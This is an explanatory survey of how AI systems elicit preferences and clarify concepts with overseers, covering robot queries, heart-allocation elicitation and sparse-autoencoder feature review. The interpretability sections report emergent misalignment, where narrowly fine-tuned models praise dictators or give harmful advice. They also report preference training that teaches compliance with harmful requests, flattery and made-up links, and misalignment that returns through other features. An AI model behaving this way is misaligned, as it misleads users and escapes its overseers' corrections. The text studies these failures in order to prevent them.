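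In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, a system using this rule found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. This rule left 67.8% of the original uncertainty, while the widest-bounds rule left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, a system using this rule asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action, and its regret was almost zero after 200 questions.

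Because the method doesn't use probabilities, a cost of 10 counts fully in the worst case even if hardly any owner would feel that strongly, so the robot may ask about far-fetched possibilities. The basic method also treats every answer as correct, so if the owner mistakenly says "no" to the question about 5, the robot permanently rules out the true cost. Exact calculation was practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation worked well.

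### Questions meant to be reused

Leaving two thirds of the uncertainty unresolved is efficient if the decision will stay the same. If the servers' workload changes, though, some of the rewards the system didn't ask about may start to matter, and it will have to ask again. When an answer has to guide many future decisions, it is worth asking about trade-offs that don't affect the current choice.

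*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to allocating donor hearts in the United States. In earlier studies, researchers often asked people which of two patients should have priority, which is close to a label query. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked what results the whole system should achieve. One question offered a choice between two sets of results. The second had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and more years of life gained per heart than the first, but 55 fewer transplants a year for people from disadvantaged communities.

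The options did not have to be achievable under any current policy, because Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a measure of people's values that would remain usable if the supply of donors, the patients or medical practice changed. They assumed that each person gives a fixed weight to each of six objectives. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have implied the opposite choice, and the system picks questions that divide the remaining possibilities roughly in half. If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, the system switches to a slower procedure with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions. In simulations, this combination needed fewer questions than minimax regret to find the weights.

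The 26 participants came from academic communities and answered about 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). The learned weights predicted 75.8% of participants' answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% excluding cases they called too close to decide. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better. These figures exclude people who gave up, on average after about eight questions, so the method suits people with some patience.

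On average, participants gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the least to the distance a heart has to travel (0.04). Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on these average weights and tested it on records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the value of an ideal policy with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing system. But a simple policy that always chose the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain reached 92% without using the weights. Most of the improvement over the existing system therefore didn't require the 40 questions. The questions made a clearer difference for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the trained policy and 60.8% under the simple one.

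## Wording the question so that a person can answer it

Suppose the coffee robot has decided to ask about the laptop. It needs a number, so the most direct question would be "What weight should I give to end-effector distance from the laptop, relative to cup orientation?" Few owners know that the end-effector is the robot's hand, and probably none has a weight in mind. A vaguer question isn't much better. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software engineering, points out that "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the system little guidance. A question about the internal state of a cache manager could be more useful, but typical users don't know the answer.

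Here are three better versions of the robot's question:

- "I don't know whether you mind the cup passing near your laptop. Does the distance matter to you?"
- "Both of these paths keep the cup upright, but one passes right beside the laptop and the other goes around it. Which do you prefer?"
- "I've learned to keep the cup upright and low, and I take no notice of the laptop. Is that right?"

The robot could also offer a list ("Should I avoid the laptop always, only when it's open, or never?") or ask an open question ("What should I be careful about when I bring your coffee?"). These forms demand different things of the owner:

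| Form | What the owner has to do | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name the concept | Understand the name and think about the concept in general | How much it matters, and any exceptions |
| Show two cases | Compare them and notice the relevant difference | The reason for the choice, and anything the two cases share |
| State what the robot has learned | Check a summary for mistakes | Concepts that the summary leaves out |
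| List interpretations | Read the list and pick one | Interpretations that are not on the list |
| Ask an open question | Think of what matters and put it into words | Whatever the owner doesn't think to mention |

### Two paths and a cue

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues combine a named concept with a pair of cases. The robot shows two paths side by side and tells the person which feature to compare. It starts from the results of ASQ, which detects neglected features from the spread of the demonstrations, and from a language model's judgement of which features are irrelevant. It then revises what it believes about each feature's weight:

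| Feature | Example | What the robot does with the evidence from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Tilt of the cup | Keeps it |
| Neglected | Distance to the laptop | Discards it and treats all weights as equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Replaces it with a weight close to zero |

The language model's votes determine how firmly the robot holds the apple's weight near zero. GPT-5.2 votes ten times on whether the apple matters, and the robot multiplies the share of "irrelevant" votes by the typical precision (one divided by the variance) of the well-taught features. If the typical precision is 4 and nine of the ten votes are "irrelevant", the precision for the apple is 3.6.

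Discarding evidence can help because demonstrations given without regard to the laptop can leave the robot with a wrong weight for it, and the robot would then use its first questions to correct the error. Once that evidence is gone, most of the robot's uncertainty is about the laptop. The robot looks for the pair of paths with the highest expected information gain, so it tends to find paths that differ in their distance to the laptop.

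With each set of questions comes a cue, which names the neglected feature and adds "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The cue also changes how the robot interprets the answers. The robot models the chance that a person prefers path A to path B as

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}, \qquad u(\tau) = \sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)$$

where $\phi_i$, $\theta_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the feature, its importance and the attention it gets, as before. Without a cue, the robot assumes equal attention to every feature. With one, it sets $\beta_i$ to zero for everything except the laptop. Suppose the owner picks a path that stays further from the laptop but tilts the cup slightly more. Without a cue, the robot treats the choice as evidence about both features. After a cue, it learns only about the laptop.

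Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a second task, in which the robot carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, revising the beliefs in this way produced paths that were 13.0% better than those of a standard learner after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The robot achieved these gains without the cue. A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero improved less. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. However, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence, so it started at a disadvantage and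 needed answers to recover.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, ten for each neglected feature, with neither the revised beliefs nor the cue, with each alone, and with both. Both changes improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each). Each had about the same effect on its own, and together they improved learning by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The cue also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and it lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

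The study made the robot's job easier in two ways. Merker and colleagues gave it the correct list of neglected features, so it never directed anyone's attention to the wrong one. They also told participants what to want, including that the cup should stay away from the laptop. The results show that a cue helps people express a preference they already have in mind, but the study didn't test how a cue affects people who don't care about the laptop.

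Comparing paths also took far less physical effort (3.8 out of 100) than guiding the robot's arm (31.7), which a separate group of 12 people did in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### When the focus is too narrow

Participants disagreed about the cue. One said that teaching was "definitely easier" once the robot had named its source of doubt. Another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and a third preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly.

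The simulations suggest that the doubters were partly right. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the cue helped for the first few questions, but then the robot's paths got worse. An owner who follows the cue keeps choosing the path further from the laptop, so the robot grows more certain that distance matters. It never learns how much tilt the owner would accept in exchange for more distance, because an owner following the cue disregards tilt.

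This becomes an error because the robot requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so a larger weight for the laptop leaves less for everything else. At a laptop weight of 0.6, the other weights can have a combined size of up to $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$. At 0.9, that limit falls to 0.44. The laptop then counts for twice as much as all the other features together, and the robot may tilt the cup to gain a few centimetres.

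Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the neglected features become clearer. The robot could, for example, drop the cue after a few questions and ask for judgements of whole paths. They have not tested when it should do this, or whether changing the instructions halfway through would confuse people.

### What the owner learns from a question

People also draw conclusions about a robot from what it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To get the most information from one answer, it might ask its owner to choose between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that doesn't. The owner would wrongly conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

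If the robot tried only to make its knowledge clear, it could go wrong in a different way. It might show one path that starts low and ends high, and another that starts high and ends low, with both stacking the dishes correctly. The owner would see that only the height is undecided. But the average height is the same in both, so the choice would teach the robot nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore score a question $Q$ on both counts:

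$$\text{score}(Q) = I(\theta; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z)$$

The first term is the expected information gain about the owner's preferences $\theta$ from the answer $q$. In the second term, $z$ is a summary of what the robot has learned, and $b_H(z)$ is how strongly the owner would believe that summary after seeing the robot's recent questions. The designer sets $\lambda$, the weight given to being understood. To estimate $b_H$, the robot assumes that people treat whatever the two paths have in common as settled and any differences between them as still open.

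An online survey of 50 people supported this assumption. Respondents saw only the questions a robot asked. When the robot was unsure only about height, they rated its understanding of the other two features 1.96 and 1.44 points higher on a five-point scale. In a separate in-person study, ten people each taught a robot arm three tasks. They found questions chosen by the combined score easier to answer than questions chosen for information alone (5.4 against 4.1 out of 7), and the robot's final behaviour matched their wishes about equally well either way.

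Habibian and colleagues then let ten other people stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. Participants answered all twelve when the questions were chosen for information alone, because they never felt confident enough to stop. The combined score produced clearer questions, so people could tell when they had finished, and they stopped after about six.

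Some participants didn't know which part of a comparison to focus on, for example when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. A cue would help, and so would a pair of paths that differ only in the uncertain feature. Such pairs can be hard to find, since moving the cup away from the laptop may bring it closer to a person. They also can't show how the owner would trade one feature against another.

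### Stating what the system has learned

With a comparison, the owner has to work out what the robot believes. The robot can instead explain its belief and let the owner reject it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, propose a method of this kind called REVEALE. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stopped for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own, so they fit several rules:

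- Stop for pedestrians.
- Stop for pedestrians with dogs.
- Stop for pedestrians or dogs.
- Stop for any object, including leaves and plastic bags.

The driver wants the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs. To check what the car has learned, a teacher picks a familiar scene, such as a person with a dog, and gets an explanation of the car's reward there, showing the reward's value and how much each feature contributes. If "dog" contributes very little, the teacher can infer that the car might not stop for a stray dog, even though the recordings never show one.

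When the teacher rejects an explanation, the car explains the same scene using another rule that fits the recordings. The teacher picks the better of the two, and the car rules out any reward function whose explanation would look more like the worse one than the better one. It repeats this until the teacher approves its explanations for all the test scenes.

In theory, the person needs to give only a few answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the explanations are random, each choice halves the number of possible rewards on average. Eliminating $x$% of the original possibilities then takes $\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$ choices, or about seven for 99%. Real explanations aren't random, however, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

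Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five simulated tasks. Extra recordings eventually stopped helping, because they came from the same source and contained no new situations, whereas feedback on explanations still improved the learned reward. The type of explanation mattered a great deal, as these average scores for the task with the dogs show:

| What the car learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
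| Recordings only | −4.19 |
| Recordings and choices between explanations that give each feature's direction | −2.01 |
| Recordings and choices between explanations that give only each feature's importance | −15.6 |
| Best possible | −2.00 |

Feedback on importance alone was worse than no feedback. The car learned that dogs mattered but not whether they were a reason to stop. "The laptop matters" also leaves out how the laptop matters, although common sense usually makes that clear.

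The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. A person would have to notice a suspiciously low number in a scene where the car does the right thing. Mahmud and colleagues did not test whether people can do this. An explanation also covers only the features the system has. If the coffee robot had no feature for the laptop, it would truthfully report that it keeps the cup upright and low, and the owner would have to notice that the laptop was missing from the report.

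### Options or an open question

People answer closed questions faster than open ones and seem to prefer them. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of agents that search for the particular object a user has in mind, 20 people took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.25 seconds to answer an open one. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions. Their answers to open questions were short, and 89.1% of those in Korean had three words or fewer. Language models playing the user wrote much longer replies, so tests with simulated users probably make open questions look more useful than they are.

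*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compares multiple-choice questions with label queries for working out which program a user wants. In a label query, the user gives the correct output for a particular input. People answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately and slightly faster. When the input was an image, they often misidentified or overlooked objects in it, which made their labels wrong.

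Any list of answers may leave out the right one. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) summarises the case for open questions in survey research. They are useful when the researcher doesn't know the range of possible answers, and they are less likely to steer people towards a particular one. A robot in a new home often doesn't know the range either. The owner may care about something that neither the robot nor its designers considered, which no question about the laptop will reveal.

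A language model can also attach an answer to each option, so the user can pick the right one without another exchange. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to do this for up to five interpretations. Given the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model writes one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

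They compared this with open clarifying questions. In that version, a model wrote a question, a larger model produced every reply a user might give, and the first model answered the request again for each reply. The table shows how often the final set of answers included all the valid ones:

| Method | Conversations about a text | Database requests |
|---|---|---|
| List interpretations with answers | 61.0% | 74.1% |
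| Ask an open question, after listing interpretations internally | 55.3% | 63.4% |
| Ask an open question without listing interpretations (untrained model) | 36.6% | 8.4% |

Much of the improvement in the open questions came from the list of interpretations. When the untrained model received the trained model's interpretations before writing its question, its result on the database requests rose from 8.4% to 59.5%. So even a system that asks open questions should first work out the possible interpretations.

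The comparison somewhat favours lists because it scores a method on finding every valid answer, while a real user wants only one. Saparina and Lapata also didn't train any model specifically to write clarifying questions, and some of the failures came from the simulated user. Lists can also make a user read past many irrelevant answers. When a question about a text was already clear, only 40.7% of the answers the trained model listed were correct.

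An open question can also be hard to answer well. If a user asks which other state ruled Silesia and the model asks whether the user means the ninth century, a plain "no" leaves several possibilities, and the user may not know enough history to be more precise. Saparina and Lapata recommend offering the interpretations as options and letting the user write a reply if none fits. They did not test which form users prefer.

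### Words that people read differently

A named concept is useful only if the system and the overseer understand the name in the same way. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) study "soft attributes", descriptions such as "original" or "well argued" that allow several reasonable interpretations. They asked 62 people to interpret some descriptions of good school essays and to rate others for softness, from 1 (a single clear meaning) to 5.

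On average, people gave higher ratings to descriptions that others had interpreted in more ways (a correlation of 0.73). But individual ratings agreed only weakly (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of this disagreement may be because people used the five-point scale differently, but a description that seems clear to one person can still seem ambiguous to another. A system can use the average rating to predict which words it will usually need to ask about, but the average is a poor guide to whether it needs to ask a particular overseer.

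More conversation doesn't always make a description clearer. The softness ratings fell by 1.94 points in written dialogues that steadily added detail, but rose by 0.73 when the speaker introduced a new aspect and by 0.52 when the speaker contradicted an earlier statement.

Holter and colleagues built a tool that uses this idea to turn descriptions into scoring programs. It starts with open questions, such as "What aspects of these research papers make them feel novel to you?" It then narrows the meaning by asking, for example, whether the person means novelty of method, application or findings. The tool estimates softness by having a language model write ten interpretations of the description and measuring how much they differ. If the estimate is high, it asks another question before proposing a program.

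In a study with 32 people, the tool did no better than an ordinary chatbot at helping them express what they meant. For a similar task, 12 would choose the tool, 16 would choose the chatbot, and four had no preference. Within a topic, the estimated softness rose after an answer almost as often as it fell (85 times versus 89).

Some participants valued the questions. One had said that a good narrative essay should be clear, and when the tool asked whether that was all, they thought of other qualities they cared about. But another complained that the tool got stuck on whether stories should leave loose ends, "which wasn't something I was interested in at all". A third felt they were running into the tool's "fundamental absence of taste".

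The study also gives a reason to be careful with requests for confirmation. A program named "creativity" may only count words, so both systems described how each program worked before asking participants to approve it, and showed its scores for the essays afterwards. Participants accepted about nine in ten programs. But when the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs gave more than half the essays a zero. Some of those zeros may be right, since a quality can be rare, but participants probably approved many programs that did not measure what they had in mind.

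An owner can check a summary more easily when it includes a consequence they might object to. The coffee robot could say, "I ignore the laptop, so I would carry a full cup over the keyboard. Is that right?" An owner who agrees with the first part may well object to the second. But the robot can only ask such a question about a concept it can put into words, and many features inside a neural network have no name.

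## Asking about features found inside a neural network

In the tank fable, nobody had listed brightness as a concept, so no question about it was ready to ask. A concept bottleneck model has the same limit, because it covers only the concepts its designers named in advance. For anything else, someone first has to find the concept inside the network and work out what it is. The usual procedure has five steps:

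1. Find a feature in the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for each input.
2. Describe the feature, either with inputs that activate it strongly or with a short label written by a language model.
3. Ask a person whether the feature should affect the task.
4. Remove the feature or keep it.
5. Test the network again.

A "feature" in this research is a pattern in the network's activations that may or may not match a concept a person would recognise.

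### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons make poor subjects for a question, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds units people can interpret more easily. Researchers train it on the activations of the network they want to study. It learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

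$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the activations, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is what the autoencoder does not capture. Training penalises large errors and large values of $f_i$, so most $f_i$ are zero for any given input.

Suppose a photograph activates a "bright sky" feature at strength 3 and a "tank tracks" feature at strength 1. To remove the sky feature, a researcher subtracts $3v_{\text{sky}}$ from the activations. This leaves everything else in place, including the error term and any trace of brightness in it. In the autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the error made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

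### Trimming a classifier by hand

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier whose training data were as ambiguous as the tank photographs. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession fitted the labels equally well.

The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would change the classifier's performance on the training data. This left 67 features that mattered. They then looked at the passages that activated each feature most and at the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. One feature, for example, promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and removed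 them. They called the method SHIFT.

The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the classifier's output matched each person's profession and how often it matched their gender. A 50% match with gender means the classifier did not rely on gender. The last column gives its accuracy on profession for the group it handled worst.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
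|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to a set of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the ambiguous data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

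On average, human judgement did as well as a procedure that used the balanced labels to find the features most responsible for the classifier's reliance on gender. Retraining on the ambiguous biographies then raised accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, without new labels. The researchers tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

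The overseers in this experiment were the researchers, who had built the ambiguity into the data and knew that gender was the shortcut. Someone who didn't already suspect a particular shortcut would probably find it harder to tell which features to reject. SHIFT has since become the basis of a standard test for sparse autoencoders, described in *Aligned Training* (2026). The test measures how cleanly a researcher can remove a known shortcut such as gender, but not whether a person would have noticed it.

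### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong concept. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which intervenes earlier. One of its targets is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. For instance, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may start to praise dictators.

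*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the method. Researchers compare the original model with a misaligned version of it to find directions that might be responsible for the misalignment. The directions come from either a sparse autoencoder or principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A person interprets them and picks out the unwanted ones. The researchers then fine-tune the original model again with those directions removed from its activations, so that training can't use them.

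The human judgement was essential. When the researchers removed the leading principal components without it, they eliminated both the misalignment and the skill they were trying to teach. They also found that adding 100 harmless answers to the training data worked just as well as the human-guided method. The method is therefore most useful when nobody can change the data.

Nadaf's own experiment shows a similar loss. Nadaf derived a set of directions from the difference between a model's activations when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf did not measure the model's general abilities, so the intervention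 may have impaired those too.

### Language models as judges

Large autoencoders have too many features for a person to read, so some researchers now ask a language model about them instead. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) does this for models that read notes on intensive-care patients and predict who will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such models can pick up on templates, separators and stock phrases that carry no information about the patient.

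Mu and Chen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that activated each feature most. In each of three runs, Gemini described the feature, assigned it to a category and judged whether it was related to mortality. They removed a feature only if all three runs classed it as an artefact of formatting or of the removal of personal details, and as unrelated to mortality. They then fine-tuned the later layers of the model without those features.

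The improvement was modest. In one setting, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived rose from 83.2% to 85.8%, but deleting the artefacts from the notes raised it to 85.5%. Across the eight main settings, this measure of accuracy rose in five and fell slightly in three. A controlled comparison gives better evidence that the judgements were informative. Blocking artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

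The three runs agreed on 88% to 93% of the artefact labels, depending on the setting, but the model could have made the same mistake in all three, and no clinician checked the labels. Whether a feature is related to mortality is also a different question from whether the prediction should depend on it. If doctors use a certain template mostly for dying patients, the template does predict death, but a hospital may not want a prediction that would change with the choice of template. All the notes came from one institution, so the study could not show whether removing such features helps at another hospital.

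A language model can also search for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), GPT-5-mini read descriptions of 4,096 directions in an image model and rated each from 1 to 5 for how strongly it related to background or location. The researchers then set every direction rated 3 or higher to zero. This saves people a lot of reading, but the researchers had to know beforehand that the background was the problem.

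### Asking before a model learns from preferences

A reward model or a chatbot trained on people's preferences can learn to favour things those people never meant to reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects before training. They applied a sparse autoencoder to Dolci, a public data set in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They grouped features that tend to occur together, measured which groups were more common in the preferred answers, and had GPT-5-mini summarise each group. A user views the summaries and examples in an interface and decides what the model may learn.

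An overseer's answer about a feature can depend on the context in which the feature appears. The question "The data reward refusals. Is that intended?" is hard to answer because an overseer may want the system to refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. The interface therefore also shows the kinds of prompts in which a pattern appears.

These measurements were good predictors of what a model would learn. Across groups of features, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes after training ($R^2 = 0.9$), or 58% for particular kinds of prompt. Training on the data taught the model to comply with harmful requests, use flattery in answers about physics, and give web links on sensitive topics that were nearly always made up.

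To discourage an unwanted concept $u$, the researchers could subtract its score from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s_u(x, y)$$

where $s_u$ measures how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. This was the most reliable of their methods for restoring refusals of harmful requests. They had less success with four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the fall in made-up links was statistically significant. Finding an unwanted concept and getting an overseer to reject it may therefore be easier than stopping a model from learning it.

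Other researchers look inside the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find unstable features that reward models rely on too heavily, and corrects for them without retraining. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward as a weighted collection of readable behaviours, so that developers can see an unwanted incentive and change its weight. It notes that readable weights don't settle whose values the model should follow. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects the reasons people give for their preferences, uses language models to condense them into named dimensions, and finds the part of the model's internal representation that corresponds to each one. Because the names come from people's own reasons, the dimensions should be easier to ask about, but they would not include a shortcut that nobody mentions.

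### Who starts the exchange

In all of these studies, researchers decided to look inside the model, chose which features to examine and decided what to ask. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool whose users also make these choices. It lists a classifier's features with the error rate on texts that activate each one, and the user picks which to investigate. Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders tried it.

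This work therefore supports checking a model's internal concepts, but it doesn't yet show a model deciding to ask about them. Marks and colleagues' estimates of each feature's effect could help a system rank its questions. The detector by Hu and colleagues already uses internal features to recognise an ambiguous request, but it would prompt a question about the user's sentence rather than about the model's own features. A system that asked about its own features would also have to notice that the overseer might object to one of them, and none of these studies tests that.

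### When the description is wrong

An overseer usually judges a feature by its description, or label, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains the usual way to write and check a label. A language model reads examples that activate the feature and writes a label of 10 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The model then uses only that label to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the label.

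In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators took a similar test. Each read descriptions of 50 features and, for each feature, picked which of two texts with similar meanings activated it. They were right 43.67 times out of 50 on average with descriptions from the best method, and 31.67 times with those from a rival method, Activation Oracles, which is not far above the 25 expected from guessing. A test like this is a sensible first check before asking an overseer about a feature.

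A feature's description can pass a check and still be misleading. *DECODE* (2026) describes "feature absorption", in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active instead. For example, a "bright sky" feature might be inactive on snowy scenes because a "snow" feature activates in its place. Looking only at pictures that activate the first feature would not reveal this, so it is better to collect pictures of bright skies independently and look for ones where the feature is inactive. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds that features that look clear on their strongest examples can stop activating when the text is paraphrased, so a check should also include paraphrases.

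Many features can also share one description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an autoencoder may have 100,000 to 10 million features, so even an accurate description may not identify which one a person has approved. It also cites evidence that a high score for a description doesn't necessarily predict what happens when researchers change the feature.

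Researchers therefore need to test what a feature does as well as what activates it. To find features that may cause emergent misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, strengthen a feature in a well-behaved model to see whether misalignment appears, then push the same feature the other way in a misaligned model to see whether it subsides. They keep only features that reliably pass both tests. Penalising random features during fine-tuning, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

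### When one concept is spread over many features

If a person rejects one "brightness" feature, the network may still have a hundred others. *AudioSAE* (2026) measured how many features carry the same information in models that process speech. For simple distinctions such as the speaker's gender, about 10 to 150 of 6,144 features carried most of the information, but erasing information completely required removing about 2,000. An overseer could therefore correctly reject the 150 most informative features and still leave the network able to distinguish men from women.

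A good check is to train a new classifier on the remaining activations and see whether it can still recover the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a related measurement for 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between cases with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, excluding cases where removal didn't reduce it at all. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

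Asking about groups of related features helps with this problem, and people seem to find groups easier to understand. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three developers rated 54 descriptions of patterns in the training of AI agents for the board game Diplomacy. The developers had built and debugged the training system but had no background in interpretability. They rated groups of features as substantially more helpful and easier to interpret than single features.

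However, groups can be too broad. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text. Most of their methods also reduced other kinds, such as tables and emojis. Methods based on individual autoencoder features had fewer side effects but removed less of the targeted formatting, possibly because bold text had separate features in different document formats. Testing related behaviours as well as the target shows whether a group is too broad or too narrow.

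### When the behaviour finds another route

Even complete removal may not last if training continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, which also made it misaligned on unrelated questions 40% of the time. They then repeated the training with a penalty on increases in misalignment along 20 features. A strong penalty lowered the rate to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. A milder penalty on the same 20 features cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad advice, with little loss of quality.

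When training went on for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned. It returned even when the researchers froze the later layers to stop them from working around the penalty. It vanished when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, so it was probably passing through that layer in features the penalty did not cover. A new search found some of these features, and penalising them along with the original set kept misalignment lower.

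This suggests that researchers should test a model again after further training, and that they should repeat the search for features instead of only checking that the old ones are still inactive. They should also repeat the search for each new version of a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model that had learned bad medical advice. Misalignment went up, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

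### When a person approves a plausible label

A person who sees a fluent label and a few matching examples may accept the label without questioning it. Participants in the essay study by Holter and colleagues accepted scoring programs in much the same way, and a feature inside a network is harder to inspect than a short program.

Reviewers can agree about a feature partly because they saw the same suggested interpretation. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted features into categories. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, and a third expert settled the rest. Both had seen the same suggestions from GPT-4o, which may explain some of their agreement, but the study was not designed to measure how much. Reviewers could instead write down their own interpretation before they see the suggested one.

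Researchers could also deliberately mix in false labels, for example by attaching "bright sky" to a feature that tracks something else. If reviewers approve 30% of those, their other approvals deserve much less trust. Before making a final decision, the overseer should also see some cases where removing the feature changes the network's answer. An overseer who had approved the label "outdoor scene" might reconsider on seeing that the network reports a tank in an empty, sunny wood, but stops doing so when the feature is removed.

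## Learning from an answer that may be wrong

A coffee robot asks its owner whether its distance from the laptop matters, and the owner, distracted by an email, says "no". If the robot treats every answer as final, it may carry coffee over the laptop for months because of one careless reply. Many experiments avoid this problem by simulating an overseer who never makes a mistake.

### Updating on an unreliable answer

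The robot updates on the owner's answer with Bayes' rule, as it did when it looked for neglected features. If the owner is never wrong, one answer settles whether the laptop matters. If the owner is right 80% of the time, a "yes" is four times as likely when the laptop matters as when it doesn't (0.8 against 0.2), so a "yes" multiplies the odds that the laptop matters by four and a "no" divides them by four.

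Take the case where the laptop has a 20% chance of mattering, the detour costs 2, and the direct path costs 10 if the laptop matters:

| | Owner always right | Owner right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing "yes" | 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
| Chance that the laptop matters after "yes" | 100% | 0.16 / 0.32 = 50% |
| Best path after "yes" | Detour, cost 2 | Detour, cost 2 |
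| Chance that the laptop matters after "no" | 0% | 0.04 / 0.68 = 5.9% |
| Best path after "no" | Direct, cost 0 | Direct, cost 0.59 |
| Expected cost after asking | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.32 × 2 + 0.68 × 0.59 = 1.04 |
| Value of the answer | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 2 − 1.04 = 0.96 |

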